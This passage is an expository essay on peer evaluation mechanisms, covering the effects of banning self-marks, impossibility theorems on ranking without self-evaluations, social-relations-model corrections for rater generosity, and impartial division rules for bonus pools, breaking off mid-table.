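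The prediction comes from another part of the model, which allows for self-deception. A student can persuade herself that she can't tell who did what, and then give everyone the same mark. This causes her the same psychological discomfort however far the mark is from what she really saw. If she has to mark herself too, equal marks leave her relative position unchanged, and Ma and colleagues expect her to choose 10 for everyone and think of herself as a generous marker. If she marks only her teammates, every point she gives them lowers her relative position, so she prefers to give them all low marks.

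The marks students gave do not support this prediction. When the teacher banned self-marks, the average mark for teammates fell by 0.03 points among men and 0.01 among women. The averages were above 9 on a scale that starts at 0, so they could have fallen much further. Women's average had risen by 0.36 the year before, when the rule on self-marks had not changed. The ban could have lowered marks while something else about the new class raised them, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly.

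The result is somewhat reassuring because students could still raise their contribution factor by marking down the best person in their group. The ban even made this slightly more effective, because in a group of six each teammate's mark now made up a fifth of the average instead of a sixth. Many groups may have avoided this by agreeing to give everyone full marks. Under the ban, every member received the same average in about a quarter of groups, almost the same proportion as in 2016/17 but lower than the 32 per cent in 2017/18. Marks from such groups would stay high under either rule, and are little help in working out who did the work.

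The marks showed no sign of becoming less informative under the ban. A student whose exam result was ten points higher received 0.26 points more from teammates on average, compared with 0.18 points in the earlier years. The difference is within the margin of error, and may come partly from the inclusion of self-marks in the earlier estimate. Almost everyone gave themselves high marks, so self-marks had little connection with exam results.

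The ban may still have changed the marks by changing who gave them. In the first two years, men marked women about a third of a point higher than they marked men with similar exam results. In the third year this difference disappeared, although the estimate is imprecise. Ma and colleagues suspect this is partly because men who would previously have abstained were now submitting marks. If so, a ban can change the remaining reports even when no rater becomes more or less honest.

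In the bonus experiment, the error in proposals fell from 14.2 to 4.8 points under the formula. Much of this improvement may come from the disappearance of self-awards, and not from employees comparing their colleagues more honestly, because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Suppose three employees each deserve 60 points, and one of them proposes 90 for herself and 45 for each colleague. Under Grieder and Schuhmacher's measure, this proposal has an average error of 20 points. If the rules forbid her to include herself and she gives each colleague 90, the error is zero after the measure's adjustment for the missing self-allocation, even though she treated her colleagues as equals both times.

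The experiment showed that proposals were fairly accurate when employees could not include themselves. About half of the proposals divided the pool between the two colleagues almost exactly in proportion to their effort, even though employees gained nothing by being fair. But employees could see one another's effort as an exact number, which real colleagues cannot.

Both studies are therefore compatible with the fourth premise, at least on honesty. Neither found that people became harsher or more careless about others when they could no longer report on themselves. The damage in the manager groups came later, when managers had to combine honest proposals that seemed to conflict.

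## How a ranking can contradict everyone's opinion

*Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings* (Ng and Sun, 2003) shows that a formula that combines honest reports but leaves out self-evaluations can rank B above A even though everyone, including B, rates A higher.

Suppose A, B and C mark everyone out of 10, including themselves:

| Marks from | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 |
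| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total with self-marks | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Total without self-marks | 9 | 14 | 9 |

All three rank A first, B second and C third, and the totals with self-marks give the same order. Without self-marks, B wins by five points and A ties with C for last.

C gave A one point more than B. The only other marks that count towards their totals are the 3 that B gave A and the 9 that A gave B. A and B use different parts of the scale, so the gap between these two marks mostly reflects A's generosity. As Olckers and Walsh explain, leaving out self-marks discards the generous mark A gave itself but keeps the one it gave B.

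Each person's total lacks the marks of one rater, and it is a different rater each time. A's total lacks marks from the most generous rater and B's lacks marks from the harshest. If each mark is the sum of the rater's generosity and the recipient's merit, A's lead over B in a group of *n* people is

(*n* − 1) × (A's merit − B's merit) − (A's generosity − B's generosity)

Here A's merit is one point higher than B's, but the marks A gives are seven points higher than those B gives, so A's lead over B is 2 × 1 − 7 = −5. With the same gaps, A and B would tie in a group of eight, and A would win in a group of nine. Differences in generosity therefore distort the ranking most in small teams whose members have similar merit.

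### Why no formula avoids the problem

Ng and Sun proved that the trouble isn't limited to adding up marks. Their theorem concerns three conditions, stated here in a form that also fits later work on the problem:

- Monotonicity: if a rater gives A a higher mark and nothing else changes, A moves ahead of anyone it was tied with and stays ahead of anyone it was already beating.
- Neutrality: the rule treats participants alike, so swapping two people's names in the reports swaps their places in the result.
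- Weak unanimity: if everyone rates A above B, including A and B themselves, the result does not place B above A. A tie is allowed.

No rule that ignores self-marks can meet all three if people can give any marks they like. Ohseto (2013) reports in *Mechanism Design in Economic Environments* that Ng and Sun's proof for weak unanimity also assumes continuity, which roughly means that a tiny change in the marks cannot overturn a clear lead. Another version of the theorem drops continuity but requires strong unanimity instead of weak unanimity. Under strong unanimity, B must not finish above A if nobody rates B higher and at least one person rates A higher.

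A rule that declared everyone equal would satisfy weak unanimity, but it would break monotonicity. Three people and a scale from 1 to 5 are enough to show why other rules fail too. Suppose they give these marks:

| Marks from | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | – | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | – |

C rates A above B. If A would have given itself a 5 and B itself a 1, then all three rate A above B, so the rule must not place B above A. Similarly, A rates B above C, and B and C might agree, so the rule must not place C above B. B rates C above A, and C and A might agree, so the rule must not place A above C. Only a three-way tie meets all three requirements.

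Now suppose A raises its mark for B from 3 to 4. A could still have given itself a 5, so the same argument applies and all three must still tie. But monotonicity requires B to move ahead, so no rule can satisfy both conditions.

A's imagined self-mark is 5 in one comparison and 1 in another, and nobody could hold both opinions at once. But the two sets of opinions produce the same table once the self-marks on the diagonal are left blank, so the designer has to choose one ranking for both.

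This argument does not use neutrality or continuity, which Ohseto proved unnecessary in 2012, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by favouring some participants over others. Monotonicity and weak unanimity conflict whenever the scale has at least *n* + 2 marks. The circular pattern above requires *n* − 1 different marks for a rater to rank the others, one mark above them and one below for the imagined self-marks, and a spare so that someone's mark can rise without changing the order.

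### How many marks a scale can have

If the scale has at most *n* + 1 marks, Ohseto showed, adding them up satisfies both monotonicity and weak unanimity. Suppose the marks run from 1 to *M* and everyone rates A above B. The other *n* − 2 raters each give A at least one point more. A gives B at most *M* − 1, because it rates itself higher, and B gives A at least 2, because it rates itself lower. A's lead is therefore at least

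(*n* − 2) + 2 − (*M* − 1) = *n* + 1 − *M*

This is never negative if *M* is at most *n* + 1. A team of four can safely use up to five marks, while a ten-point scale needs at least nine people. When *M* equals *n* + 1, A and B may tie even though everyone prefers A.

Ohseto suggests that such rules could be used when universities rate one another and in judged sports such as figure skating. The scales in these settings often have many steps. If raters mark out of 10 in steps of 0.1, they have 101 marks to choose from, and the guarantee then requires at least 100 participants.

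Strong unanimity is even more restrictive, because it is compatible with monotonicity only on a scale with two marks. Suppose A gives both itself and B a 3, B gives both itself and A a 1, and C gives A a 2 and B a 1. Nobody rates B above A, and C rates A higher, but B beats A by 4 points to 3 when self-evaluations are left out. Adding people who rate A and B equally would not change the order.

### Replacing marks with rankings

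Ng and Sun found no ideal remedy, but thought some proposals would be acceptable in most cases. One way to remove the effect of differences in generosity is to count only how each rater orders the others. In the first example, each person could give two points to the better of the other two and one point to the worse. A then gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, which matches everyone's opinion. This is a version of the Borda rule, which awards points according to people's positions in each ranking.

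Rankings discard how much better a rater thinks one person is than another. They also break monotonicity, since A could raise its mark for B from 9 to 10 without affecting the result. And they can conflict in ways that no formula can resolve, as Ando, Ohara and Yamamoto (2003), in *Impossibility Theorems on Mutual Evaluation*, proved. Their argument relies on a circular pattern like this one:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
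|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
| Ben | Carla | Dev | Ana |
| Carla | Dev | Ana | Ben |
| Dev | Ana | Ben | Carla |

Suppose Carla and Dev both rank Ana above Ben, and Ana and Dev both rank Ben above Carla. Ana and Ben both rank Carla above Dev, and Ben and Carla both rank Dev above Ana. If the final ranking must follow everyone outside a pair whenever they all agree about that pair, it must place Ana above Ben, Ben above Carla, Carla above Dev, and Dev above Ana, which is impossible. The same contradiction can arise with 100 people arranged in a circle, even though all 98 people outside each pair of neighbours agree about that pair.

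The requirement to follow unanimous outsiders is a version of the Pareto principle. It differs from Ng and Sun's unanimity because it ignores what the two people being compared think of themselves. In Arrow's theorem on voting, where everyone ranks every candidate, a rule can satisfy the Pareto principle by letting one voter dictate the result. This solution isn't available in peer evaluation because nobody ranks the whole group.

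Under the Borda rule, all four people in the circle get six points. A tie is acceptable under a weaker Pareto principle, which forbids only reversing the outsiders' unanimous view. The Borda rule always satisfies this principle, but it lets opinions about Carla affect whether Ana beats Ben. If Dev moves Carla from below Ben to between Ana and Ben, Ana's lead over Ben grows by a point, although Dev still ranks Ana above Ben.

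Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives rules this out, because it requires the order of Ana and Ben to depend only on how people rank those two against each other. Ando and colleagues showed that the only rule that satisfies both this condition and the weaker Pareto principle always ranks everyone equal.

The proof starts with the circle, where the weaker principle forces everyone to tie. Under independence, two people must then tie whenever all the outsiders agree about them, because the outsiders could have expressed the same views as part of a circle. If everyone ranks Carla below both Ana and Ben, Carla must tie with each of them, so Ana and Ben must tie with each other, whichever of them people prefer. Independence then extends this tie to every case where people have the same views about Ana and Ben.

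Ando and colleagues proved that even without the Pareto principle, any rule satisfying independence must fix the relative position of at least one pair, whatever people report.

### When people evaluate only some of the others

Evaluations can be missing for reasons other than self-exclusion, such as when a reviewer has a conflict of interest or lacks the expertise. *Aggregating Incomplete Rankings* (Okumura, 2024) identifies which patterns of missing evaluations can produce a ranking that contradicts everyone's opinion.

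In a graph where each candidate is a dot, a line connects two dots if at least one person evaluates both candidates. Some rule can satisfy the full Pareto principle if and only if, for every closed loop of lines, one person evaluates all the candidates in it. Peer evaluation fails this test because a loop passes through the whole group and nobody evaluates everyone in it.

Other patterns pass, such as when some reviewers evaluate projects 1 to 4, others evaluate 4 to 6, and the rest evaluate 6 and 7. Any two of these sets share at most one project, so every loop stays within a single reviewer's set. A grant committee also passes if at least one member has no conflicts and evaluates every applicant.

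That last solution has a drawback. Ohbo, Tsurutani and colleagues, in *Social Welfare Function for Restricted Preference Domain*, consider pupils who rank all their classmates but not themselves, and a teacher who ranks the whole class. Adding the teacher allows the class ranking to satisfy the Pareto principle. But if the designer also requires independence, the ranking must follow the teacher whenever the teacher prefers one pupil to another. Without independence, the teacher needs less power. The designer can keep every comparison on which the teacher and all the pupils who rank that pair agree, and settle the others in any way that doesn't create a circle.

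Okumura counted how often such problems arise with three people and three candidates. If each person evaluates at least two candidates, there are 64 possible patterns of who evaluates whom. In 21 of them, a rule can satisfy both the Pareto principle and independence without a dictator. In 37, only a rule with a dictator can satisfy both, and in the remaining six no rule can. These six are the patterns in which each person leaves out a different candidate, as happens when three colleagues evaluate one another but not themselves.

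### Rescaling each person's marks

A designer can keep more of the information in marks by rescaling each rater's marks to the same total. If each rater in the first example has 100 points, A's marks of 9 and 8 become 52.9 for B and 47.1 for C. Rescaling all the marks gives A 129.5 points, B 98.4 and C 72.1, so the order is right again.

Rescaling removes the difference between someone who thinks all their colleagues are excellent and someone who thinks they are all poor. It can also still contradict everyone's opinion, because the value of A's mark for B now depends on what A thinks of C:

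| Marks from | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total after removing self-marks and rescaling | 71.2 | 135.5 | 93.3 |

All three rate A above B, but B ranks first and A ranks last. B gets 90 of the 100 points in A's row because A thinks little of C, while A gets only 16.7 points in B's row because B thinks highly of C. Rescaling would always put people in the right order if everyone agreed on how much each person had contributed relative to the others. A statistical model could instead estimate each rater's generosity, but it would also need assumptions about how people mark.

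### Using a coarse scale in a large group

Carvalho and Larson rescale marks in their reward-sharing mechanism, so they had to decide what it means for the resulting shares to be fair. They wanted anyone who "unanimously receives better evaluations than a peer" to get a larger share than that peer. Without self-marks, A and B cannot compare themselves with each other, so Carvalho and Larson pair the marks they give each other. A's share must be larger than B's if

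- every other agent marks A above B, and
- the mark B gives A is higher than the mark A gives B.

The second requirement again compares marks from two different raters. In the first example, C marks A above B, but B gives A only 3 while A gives B 9. So the definition does not require A to receive more, and B's win counts as fair even though everyone, including B, thinks A is better.

Simply adding up the marks always satisfies this definition, because every mark A receives is higher than the mark for B with which it is paired. Carvalho and Larson's mechanism could violate it, since rescaling can make a lower mark worth more money, and truth-telling scores also affect the shares. They prove that the mechanism is fair if

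*M* ≤ √(*n* − 2) and α ≤ *V* ÷ (3*Mn*² ln(*M* ÷ ε))

where, as before, *V* is the reward, α is the weight on the truth-telling score and ε is the small adjustment for zeros.

To see where the limit on *M* comes from, suppose every other agent marks A above B. Each of these *n* − 2 agents gives A at least one point more, and rescaling makes a point worth at least *V*/((*n* − 1)*M*). B's mark for A is worth at least that much too. A's mark for B is worth at most *MV*/(*n* − 1). After dividing by *n*, as the mechanism does, A's lead is at least

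*V*(*n* − 1 − *M*²) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)*M*)

This is positive if *M*² is at most *n* − 2. The limit on α then keeps differences in truth-telling scores from cancelling the lead.

The proof does not use the second requirement in the definition, so it would work even if B gave A the lowest mark and A gave B the highest. The two limits therefore guarantee that A receives more than B whenever all the others mark A higher, which is more than Carvalho and Larson's definition requires. This guarantee also covers the case that troubled Ng and Sun.

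But the limits require at least 11 people for three marks and at least 27 for five. The weight on honesty must also be very small. In the six-agent example, α can be at most about 0.87, whereas the limit for ruling out negative shares is 7.9.

As with the limit for negative shares, a higher weight may often be harmless in practice. In the six-agent example, everyone who rates both B and E gives B the better mark, and E marks B higher than B marks E. B leads E by 105.49 on marks and trails by 0.21 on truth-telling score, so the weight would have to exceed about 500 to put E ahead.

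Carvalho and Larson's simulations with 100 honest agents produced no unfair shares at weights up to 500. This is weak evidence that high weights are safe. The agents' marks appear to have been independent random draws. If so, the chance of one particular agent beating another on all 99 paired marks was less than one in 10²⁹, and the simulations would almost never have produced a case where the fairness definition applied.

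A coarse scale also hides small differences of opinion. Suppose everyone thinks A is slightly better than B, but the only marks are 1 and 2. The others give both a 2. A is generous and gives B a 2, while B is strict and gives A a 1. B finishes ahead of A, however large the group is.

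## What can be inferred from the evaluations that remain

In Ng and Sun's three-person example, B beat A on received marks although everyone rated A higher. The marks still contained enough information to put A and B in the right order. A marked B one point above C, B marked A two points above C, and C marked A one point above B. All three comparisons fit a ranking in which A is one point better than B, and B is one point better than C. Adding up the marks lost this information, but a designer can recover it by treating the excluded self-evaluations as missing data.

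### Correcting an average for the missing mark

Psychologists face the same blank diagonal when they ask everyone in a group to rate everyone else, which they call a round-robin design. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model for such ratings in the late 1970s. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write each rating as the sum of four parts. In the terms of peer evaluation, these are:

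mark from *i* to *j* = overall mean + *i*'s generosity + *j*'s quality + *i*'s particular opinion of *j*

Generosity and quality are measured relative to the rest of the group, so each adds up to zero across the group's members. Without that convention, adding a point to everyone's quality and subtracting one from everyone's generosity would leave every mark unchanged.

Suppose for now that nobody has particular opinions. The average mark that *j* receives contains the overall mean, *j*'s quality and the average generosity of the other *n* − 1 people. Because everyone's generosity adds up to zero, the others' generosity adds up to minus *j*'s own. Therefore:

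mean received by *j* = overall mean + *j*'s quality − *j*'s generosity ÷ (*n* − 1)

So a plain average is too low by the person's own generosity, measured relative to the group's average, divided by *n* − 1. A's generosity is 3.67 points above average, which lowers A's score by 1.83 points. B's is 3.33 points below, which raises B's score by 1.67. If people also marked themselves, every rater's generosity would affect everyone equally, and the plain average would be enough.

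The average mark that *j* gives has the opposite problem, because *j* never marks *j*:

mean given by *j* = overall mean + *j*'s generosity − *j*'s quality ÷ (*n* − 1)

Dividing the second equation by *n* − 1 and adding it to the first removes *j*'s generosity. Solving for quality then gives the correction that Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, apply to ratings within families:

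quality = (*n* − 1)²/(*n*(*n* − 2)) × mean received + (*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 2)) × mean given − (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2) × overall mean

With three people, the multipliers are 4/3, 2/3 and 2. The overall mean in the example is 5.33, so A's quality is 4/3 × 4.5 + 2/3 × 8.5 − 2 × 5.33 = 1.

| | Marks received | Mean received | Mean given | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
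| B | 9, 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8, 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1 |

The model can also fill in the diagonal. Adding the overall mean to each person's generosity and quality gives self-marks of 10, 2 and 4, the same as in the original example. They match exactly because the example contains no particular opinions. In a real team, the filled-in mark is only what a person would give themselves if they shared their colleagues' view of them.

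Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people. B receives the highest average rating, 4.8, and F comes second with 4.6. But F is the most generous rater and B the harshest. The correction gives F a score of 0.88 and B a score of 0.38, which moves F into first place.

### Who can change a corrected score

The marks people give do not affect their own scores, even though the formula includes them. If A adds a point to a mark it gives, the mean of the marks it gives rises by 1/(*n* − 1), which adds 1/(*n*(*n* − 2)) to A's score. The overall mean also rises, by 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which lowers A's score by the same 1/(*n*(*n* − 2)).

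An equivalent calculation makes this easier to see. For each of the other raters, the difference is their mark for *j* minus the average mark they gave everyone else, and *j*'s score is the sum of these differences divided by *n*. For A's score, the differences are 3 − 1 = 2 from B and 6 − 5 = 1 from C, which gives (2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1 without using any of A's own marks.

A designer can therefore pay people according to their corrected scores without giving them a reason to misreport. Suppose A, B and C each receive $4,000 plus $600 per point. A gets $4,600, B $4,000 and C $3,400. The scores always add up to zero, so the payments add up to $12,000. If marks run from 0 to 10, no score can fall below −6.67, so at this rate nobody can owe money.

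Although the corrected score is impartial, giving the whole $12,000 to the person with the highest score would bring the incentive back. B cannot change their own score of 0, but can change A's and C's. If B gives A a 1 and C a 2, instead of a 3 and a 1, all three score 0 and B has a one-in-three chance of the prize.

Even payment by score stops being impartial if the designer has to estimate missing marks. *TripleR*, by Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle, describes software that replaces a missing mark with the average of two means, the mean of the marks the rater gave and the mean of the marks the recipient received. In their simulations this caused little bias if a group of four had no more than one missing mark, or a group of six no more than four. But if Ben did not mark Carla, the software would estimate his mark partly from Ana's mark for Carla. Ana could then mark Carla down to lower that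 estimate, which would widen Ana's lead over Carla in Ben's marks and raise Ana's score.

### Particular opinions and chance

Raters do have particular opinions, which the correction cannot remove. In the example where rescaling failed because A and B disagreed sharply about C, the corrected scores are −2.33 for A, 2.33 for B and 0 for C, so B still wins even though everyone rates A above B. Because the corrected score satisfies monotonicity, Ng and Sun's theorem implies that such cases exist.

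Much of a mark can depend on the rater's opinion of that particular person. Schönbrodt and colleagues cite estimates that such opinions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in how much people like one another. The rater's general tendency to like people explains 10 to 20 per cent, and how likeable the other person is explains about the same. Marks for work can also have this weakness. *Narcissism in Action*, a study of teams in escape rooms, found that some people were consistently rated as more hardworking than others, but found no significant consistent differences in ratings of competence.

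When each person marks each colleague only once, a designer cannot tell a person's particular opinion of a colleague from a marking error. Nestler and colleagues explain that the model combines the two in a single term. Separating them takes at least two measurements, such as marks on two occasions or on two related questions.

Even if everyone in a group were equally good, a few raters' particular opinions would give them different scores. In Kenny's six-person example, the estimates of generosity have a variance of 1.77, and he calculates that particular opinions contribute about 0.47 of it. They contribute the same amount to the variance of the quality scores, because the two formulas are symmetric. But the quality scores have a variance of only 0.31, less than particular opinions alone would be expected to produce. F's lead over B may therefore be due to chance, and a designer who paid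 people by these scores could be rewarding chance differences.

The problem gets worse as groups get smaller, because each score is based on fewer marks. Adding raters helps, but using a better formula to combine the same marks does not.

### Why two people cannot be compared

The multipliers in the correction divide by *n* − 2, so the correction is undefined for a group of two. In such a group, it is impossible to tell differences in quality from differences in generosity using the marks alone. If Ana gives Ben an 8 and Ben gives Ana a 6, Ben may be two points better than Ana, or they may be equally good and Ana two points more generous.

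Asking them again would not help, because each new mark Ana gives Ben would still combine Ana's generosity with Ben's quality. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) sets a related requirement that, in models of ratings within pairs, people must be able to belong to more than one pair.

If Carla marks both Ana and Ben, her generosity affects both marks equally, so the difference between the marks is a direct comparison of Ana with Ben. Ana's marks for herself and Ben could also provide this comparison, but only if she judged herself as fairly as she judged him.

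### Why fixed shares underpay the best workers

A similar problem arises when each person divides an equal share of a pool of money among the others. Under the formula in Grieder and Schuhmacher's bonus experiment, the only person who worked would have to give her colleagues a third of what she had added to the pool.

Grieder and Schuhmacher work out what happens when the first employee's colleagues contribute too. In each row below, she puts in 40 points, which adds 60 to the pool, and everyone divides their third honestly.

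| Effort | Pool | Fair bonuses | Bonuses from fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 0, 0 | 60 | 60, 0, 0 | 40, 10, 10 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 90 | 60, 30, 0 | 50, 40, 0 |
| 40, 20, 20 | 120 | 60, 30, 30 | 53.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 150 | 60, 60, 30 | 58.3, 58.3, 33.3 |

The first employee's loss shrinks from 20 points to 1.7 as the others do more. It also shrinks in larger teams, because each person gives away a smaller part of the pool. A member who does all the work receives two-thirds of the pool in a team of three and nine-tenths in a team of ten.

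The loss weakens the incentive to work. Even if everyone divides the money honestly, each point of effort must add more than *n*/(*n* − 1) points to the pool for full effort by everyone to be the only equilibrium. This threshold is 1.5 points in a team of three and about 1.11 in a team of ten. A point of effort in the experiment added exactly 1.5 points, so the only member of a three-person team to work could only break even.

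The ratios in people's proposals contain enough information to avoid the loss. In the earlier example, A, B and C deserve 30, 60 and 90 points from a pool of 180. Averaging their honest proposals gives them 35, 64 and 81, but a manager can recover the fair amounts from the ratios in A's and B's proposals.

But A can take advantage of a manager who does this by claiming that B deserves nothing and C deserves everything. The manager will conclude that only A and C should get anything, in the ratio of one to three that B reported, so A gets 45 instead of 30. Relying on ratios lets A reduce the total that B and C receive and keep the difference, whereas averaging fixed shares prevented this because A's proposal always gave them the same total.

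### An impartial division among three people

The remedy is to calculate each person's share only from ratios that other people report. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) do this by asking each participant how much the others deserve relative to one another. They require the rule to be impartial and consensual, where consensual means that if some division agrees with every reported ratio, the rule must choose it.

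For three people, A's share is

pool ÷ (1 + C's share relative to A's, according to B + B's share relative to A's, according to C)

In the example, B says that C deserves three times as much as A, and C says that B deserves twice as much as A. A's share is therefore 180 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2) = 30. The same calculation gives B 60 and C 90.

If A now pretends that B and C deserve equal amounts, A still gets 30. B's share rises to 72 and C's falls to 77.1. The three shares add up to 179.1, so the rule leaves 0.9 points unallocated.

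No other rule for three people is both impartial and consensual. Whatever B and C report, A could have sent a report that agreed with both of theirs, and consensus would then determine A's share. Impartiality prevents A's report from changing that share, so A must receive the same amount whatever A actually reports. The same applies to B and C, so the two requirements determine all three shares.

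However, the rule pays out the whole pool only when the reports are consistent, and the unspent share can be large. Suppose A says that B deserves twice as much as C, B says that C deserves twice as much as A, and C says that A deserves twice as much as B. Each person gets two-sevenths of the pool, and one-seventh goes unspent. If each says "ten times" instead of "twice", 73 per cent goes unspent.

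De Clippel and colleagues point out that waste gives participants a collective incentive to discuss their opinions and agree before they report. But it doesn't ensure that they agree on the truth. Three people who agree to rate everyone equally would also receive the whole pool.

Paying people by their corrected scores always distributes all the money, even with three people. But because it bases differences in pay on differences between marks, someone whom everybody considers twice as deserving may not get twice as much.

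### Dividing the whole pool among four or more

With four or more people, at least two outsiders can compare any pair. A designer can combine their ratios, for example by taking a geometric mean, but applying the same formula to the combined ratios would still leave money unspent when people disagree. De Clippel and colleagues solve this by letting the participants take turns to collect what is left:

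1. Divide the pool into as many equal parts as there are people.
2. For each part, name a different person to receive the remainder.
3. Ignore that person's report and use the others' ratios to calculate everyone else's share of the part.
4. Give whatever is left of the part to the named person.

The named person's report cannot affect the remainder, because the calculation doesn't use it. Each person's share of the other parts depends only on ratios that other people reported. The rule is therefore impartial, and it distributes the whole pool.

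Ana's team has $12,000, so each part is $3,000. Take the part in which Dev gets the remainder. Ben and Carla both gave Ana 50 points and Dev 20, so Dev deserves 0.4 times as much as Ana. Carla gave Ben 30 points, or 0.6 times as many as Ana, and Ben gave Carla 30 as well. Ana's share of this part is

$3,000 ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6) = $1,154

Ben and Carla get $707 each by the same method, which leaves $432 for Dev. Adding up the four parts gives these payments:

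| | Original bonus rule | Impartial division |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,200 | $4,376 |
| Ben | $3,000 | $2,950 |
| Carla | $3,000 | $2,950 |
| Dev | $1,800 | $1,724 |

The original rule made Ana give a quarter of the bonus to her colleagues, although each of them had given her the most points. The impartial division corrects for this, and it would have matched the reports exactly if they had been fully consistent. When reports are nearly consistent, the result is close to the division they nearly agree on.

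The designer can choose how to combine the ratios. With a geometric mean, a claim that someone deserves twice as much and a claim that they deserve half as much cancel out. A median limits the influence of one extreme opinion if there are enough raters. Neither method prevents two friends from exaggerating each other's contributions.

Ratios are also a problem when someone deserves nothing. The basic rule requires everyone to report a positive share for every colleague, but de Clippel et al. sketch an extension that allows zeros. Under this extension, the lone worker in the bonus experiment would receive all 60 points if both colleagues said she had done everything.

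### Ranking people who know only some of the others

In a large organisation, people may be able to compare only those they work with. De Clippel and colleagues' method still works if every pair of people has at least two outsiders who can evaluate both. *Friend-based Ranking* (Bloch and Olckers, 2018) examines what a planner needs to produce a ranking instead of a division of money.

In the model, people form a network, and each person knows how they and their direct contacts rank against one another. They can say who is better but not by how much. Everyone cares only about their own place in the ranking. The planner cannot use payments or exclude anyone as a punishment. The planner wants a ranking that is consistent with everything the group collectively knows, and wants honesty to be each person's best choice when the others are honest.

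Bloch and Olckers prove that this is possible if and only if every two people who know each other have a contact in common. To guarantee a complete ranking whatever the true order is, the planner needs every pair in the group to have a common contact, including pairs who have never met.

To see why a third person is necessary, suppose that only Ana and Ben can compare Ana with Ben, and that everyone knows they are the bottom two. If they agree on who is worse, that person must come last. Now suppose each claims to be better than the other. Whichever of them is lying must still come last, because a lie must not help the person who tells it. But the planner receives the same two reports whether Ana or Ben is lying, and cannot put both of them last.

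If Ana and Ben have a mutual friend, Carla, the planner has three reports on which of them is better and can ignore anyone who disagrees with the other two. What people say about themselves can therefore support a comparison but cannot be its only basis.

Discarding people's comparisons of themselves with others doesn't always stop them from raising their own rank by lying about others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all know one another, but Dev knows only Ana. From best to worst, the true order is Dev, Ben, Ana, Carla. Carla can report that Ben is better than Ana, and Ben can report that Ana is better than Carla. Only Ana can compare Dev with Ben and Carla. If she tells the truth, she comes third. But if she says that Dev is worse than Carla, the planner infers from Ben's report that Dev is also worse than Ana, and she moves up to second.

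The planner can avoid this by splitting people into two groups and having each evaluate only the other, as the partition method does for prizes. Nobody can then improve their position by lying. But no one compares members of different groups, so the planner has to combine the two rankings arbitrarily.

Transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C, sometimes fills gaps in the comparisons. Suppose four people stand in a line and each knows only their neighbours. If merit rises steadily along the line, their combined knowledge gives a complete ranking. But if the two in the middle are both better than the two at the ends, their knowledge doesn't show how the two at the ends rank against each other.

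A complete ranking is possible even when some people don't know each other. The sparsest network that works for an odd number of people is a "windmill", in which one person knows everyone and the rest form pairs who know each other. For seven people this takes nine links, compared with 21 if everyone knew everyone. This design could suit a grant competition in which one central reviewer reads every proposal, but that reviewer would have to make most of the comparisons.

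The original result also assumes that nobody makes mistakes about their contacts. In practice, the person who disagrees with the other two may be honest but wrong, or the only one who is right. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (Bloch and Olckers, 2021) extends the model to allow for errors.

### What colleagues cannot report

None of these methods can recover what only the person being evaluated knows, such as the nights Dev spent on repairs. The impartial division cuts his pay from $1,800 to $1,724 because it follows his colleagues' opinions more closely than the original bonus rule does. If Dev is right that he did 30 per cent of the work, he should get $3,600, and the more sophisticated method underpays him by more than the original rule does.

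The remaining marks can show a person's reputation but not how it differs from the person's own view. To measure that difference, the designer needs self-marks and has to interpret them according to how generously each person marks. In the three-person example, a self-mark of 10 from A would match A's reputation, because A marks everyone generously. A self-mark of 5 from B would be three points above B's reputation, even though it is half of A's self-mark. *Narcissism in Action* also needed self-ratings, because it measured agreement between people and their teammates by correlating self-ratings with teammates' ratings.

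Finding out whether people know their own reputations also requires self-predictions, which may not be possible to infer from the marks people give. Such inference would rely on people's tendency to expect others to feel about them as they feel about others. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, reports that family members, friends and co-workers assumed that others were as attracted to them as they were to those others, although attraction was reciprocated much less than they assumed. Marks for work may not follow this pattern. Dev gave Ana 40 points and Ben and Carla 30 each, but he expected only 20 from each of them, which could not have been inferred from the marks he gave.

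## When a mechanism should ask for self-reports

Dev's colleagues cannot report the nights he spent on repairs, so a designer who wants to know about them has to ask Dev. The second premise in the case for self-exclusion was that a mechanism can remove the bias in his answer only by excluding the answer. Subtracting the bias doesn't work well, but a designer can also change the question or limit what the answer affects.

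### Letting candidates choose how to be judged

*Self-evaluations* (Silva, 2020) studies when an unverifiable self-report is useful. In the model, an evaluator wants to give a candidate a reward, such as a pay rise, only if the candidate's value exceeds the reward's cost. The candidate wants the reward regardless, and he knows more about his value than the evaluator, who sees only an imperfect signal of it, such as a test result. Before the signal arrives, the evaluator commits to a rule for combining it with the candidate's report.

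Self-reports add nothing when all good candidates want to be judged the same way. Silva gives the example of a telemarketing firm that cares only about selling. Better salespeople tend to have better sales records, so every good worker would ask to be judged on sales, and the firm could work that out without asking. The formal condition is that the possible signals can be put in a single order where each signal is more typical of any good candidate, relative to any bad one, than the signal below it.

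Self-reports can help when good candidates differ. Suppose a candidate's value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and the reward costs 0.5. The signal is either high or low, and candidates worth 0.6 usually get a low signal, perhaps because the test doesn't measure what they are good at.

| Value | Value minus cost | Chance of a high signal | Chance of reward if only a high signal earns it | Chance of reward if the candidate chooses the signal |
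|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
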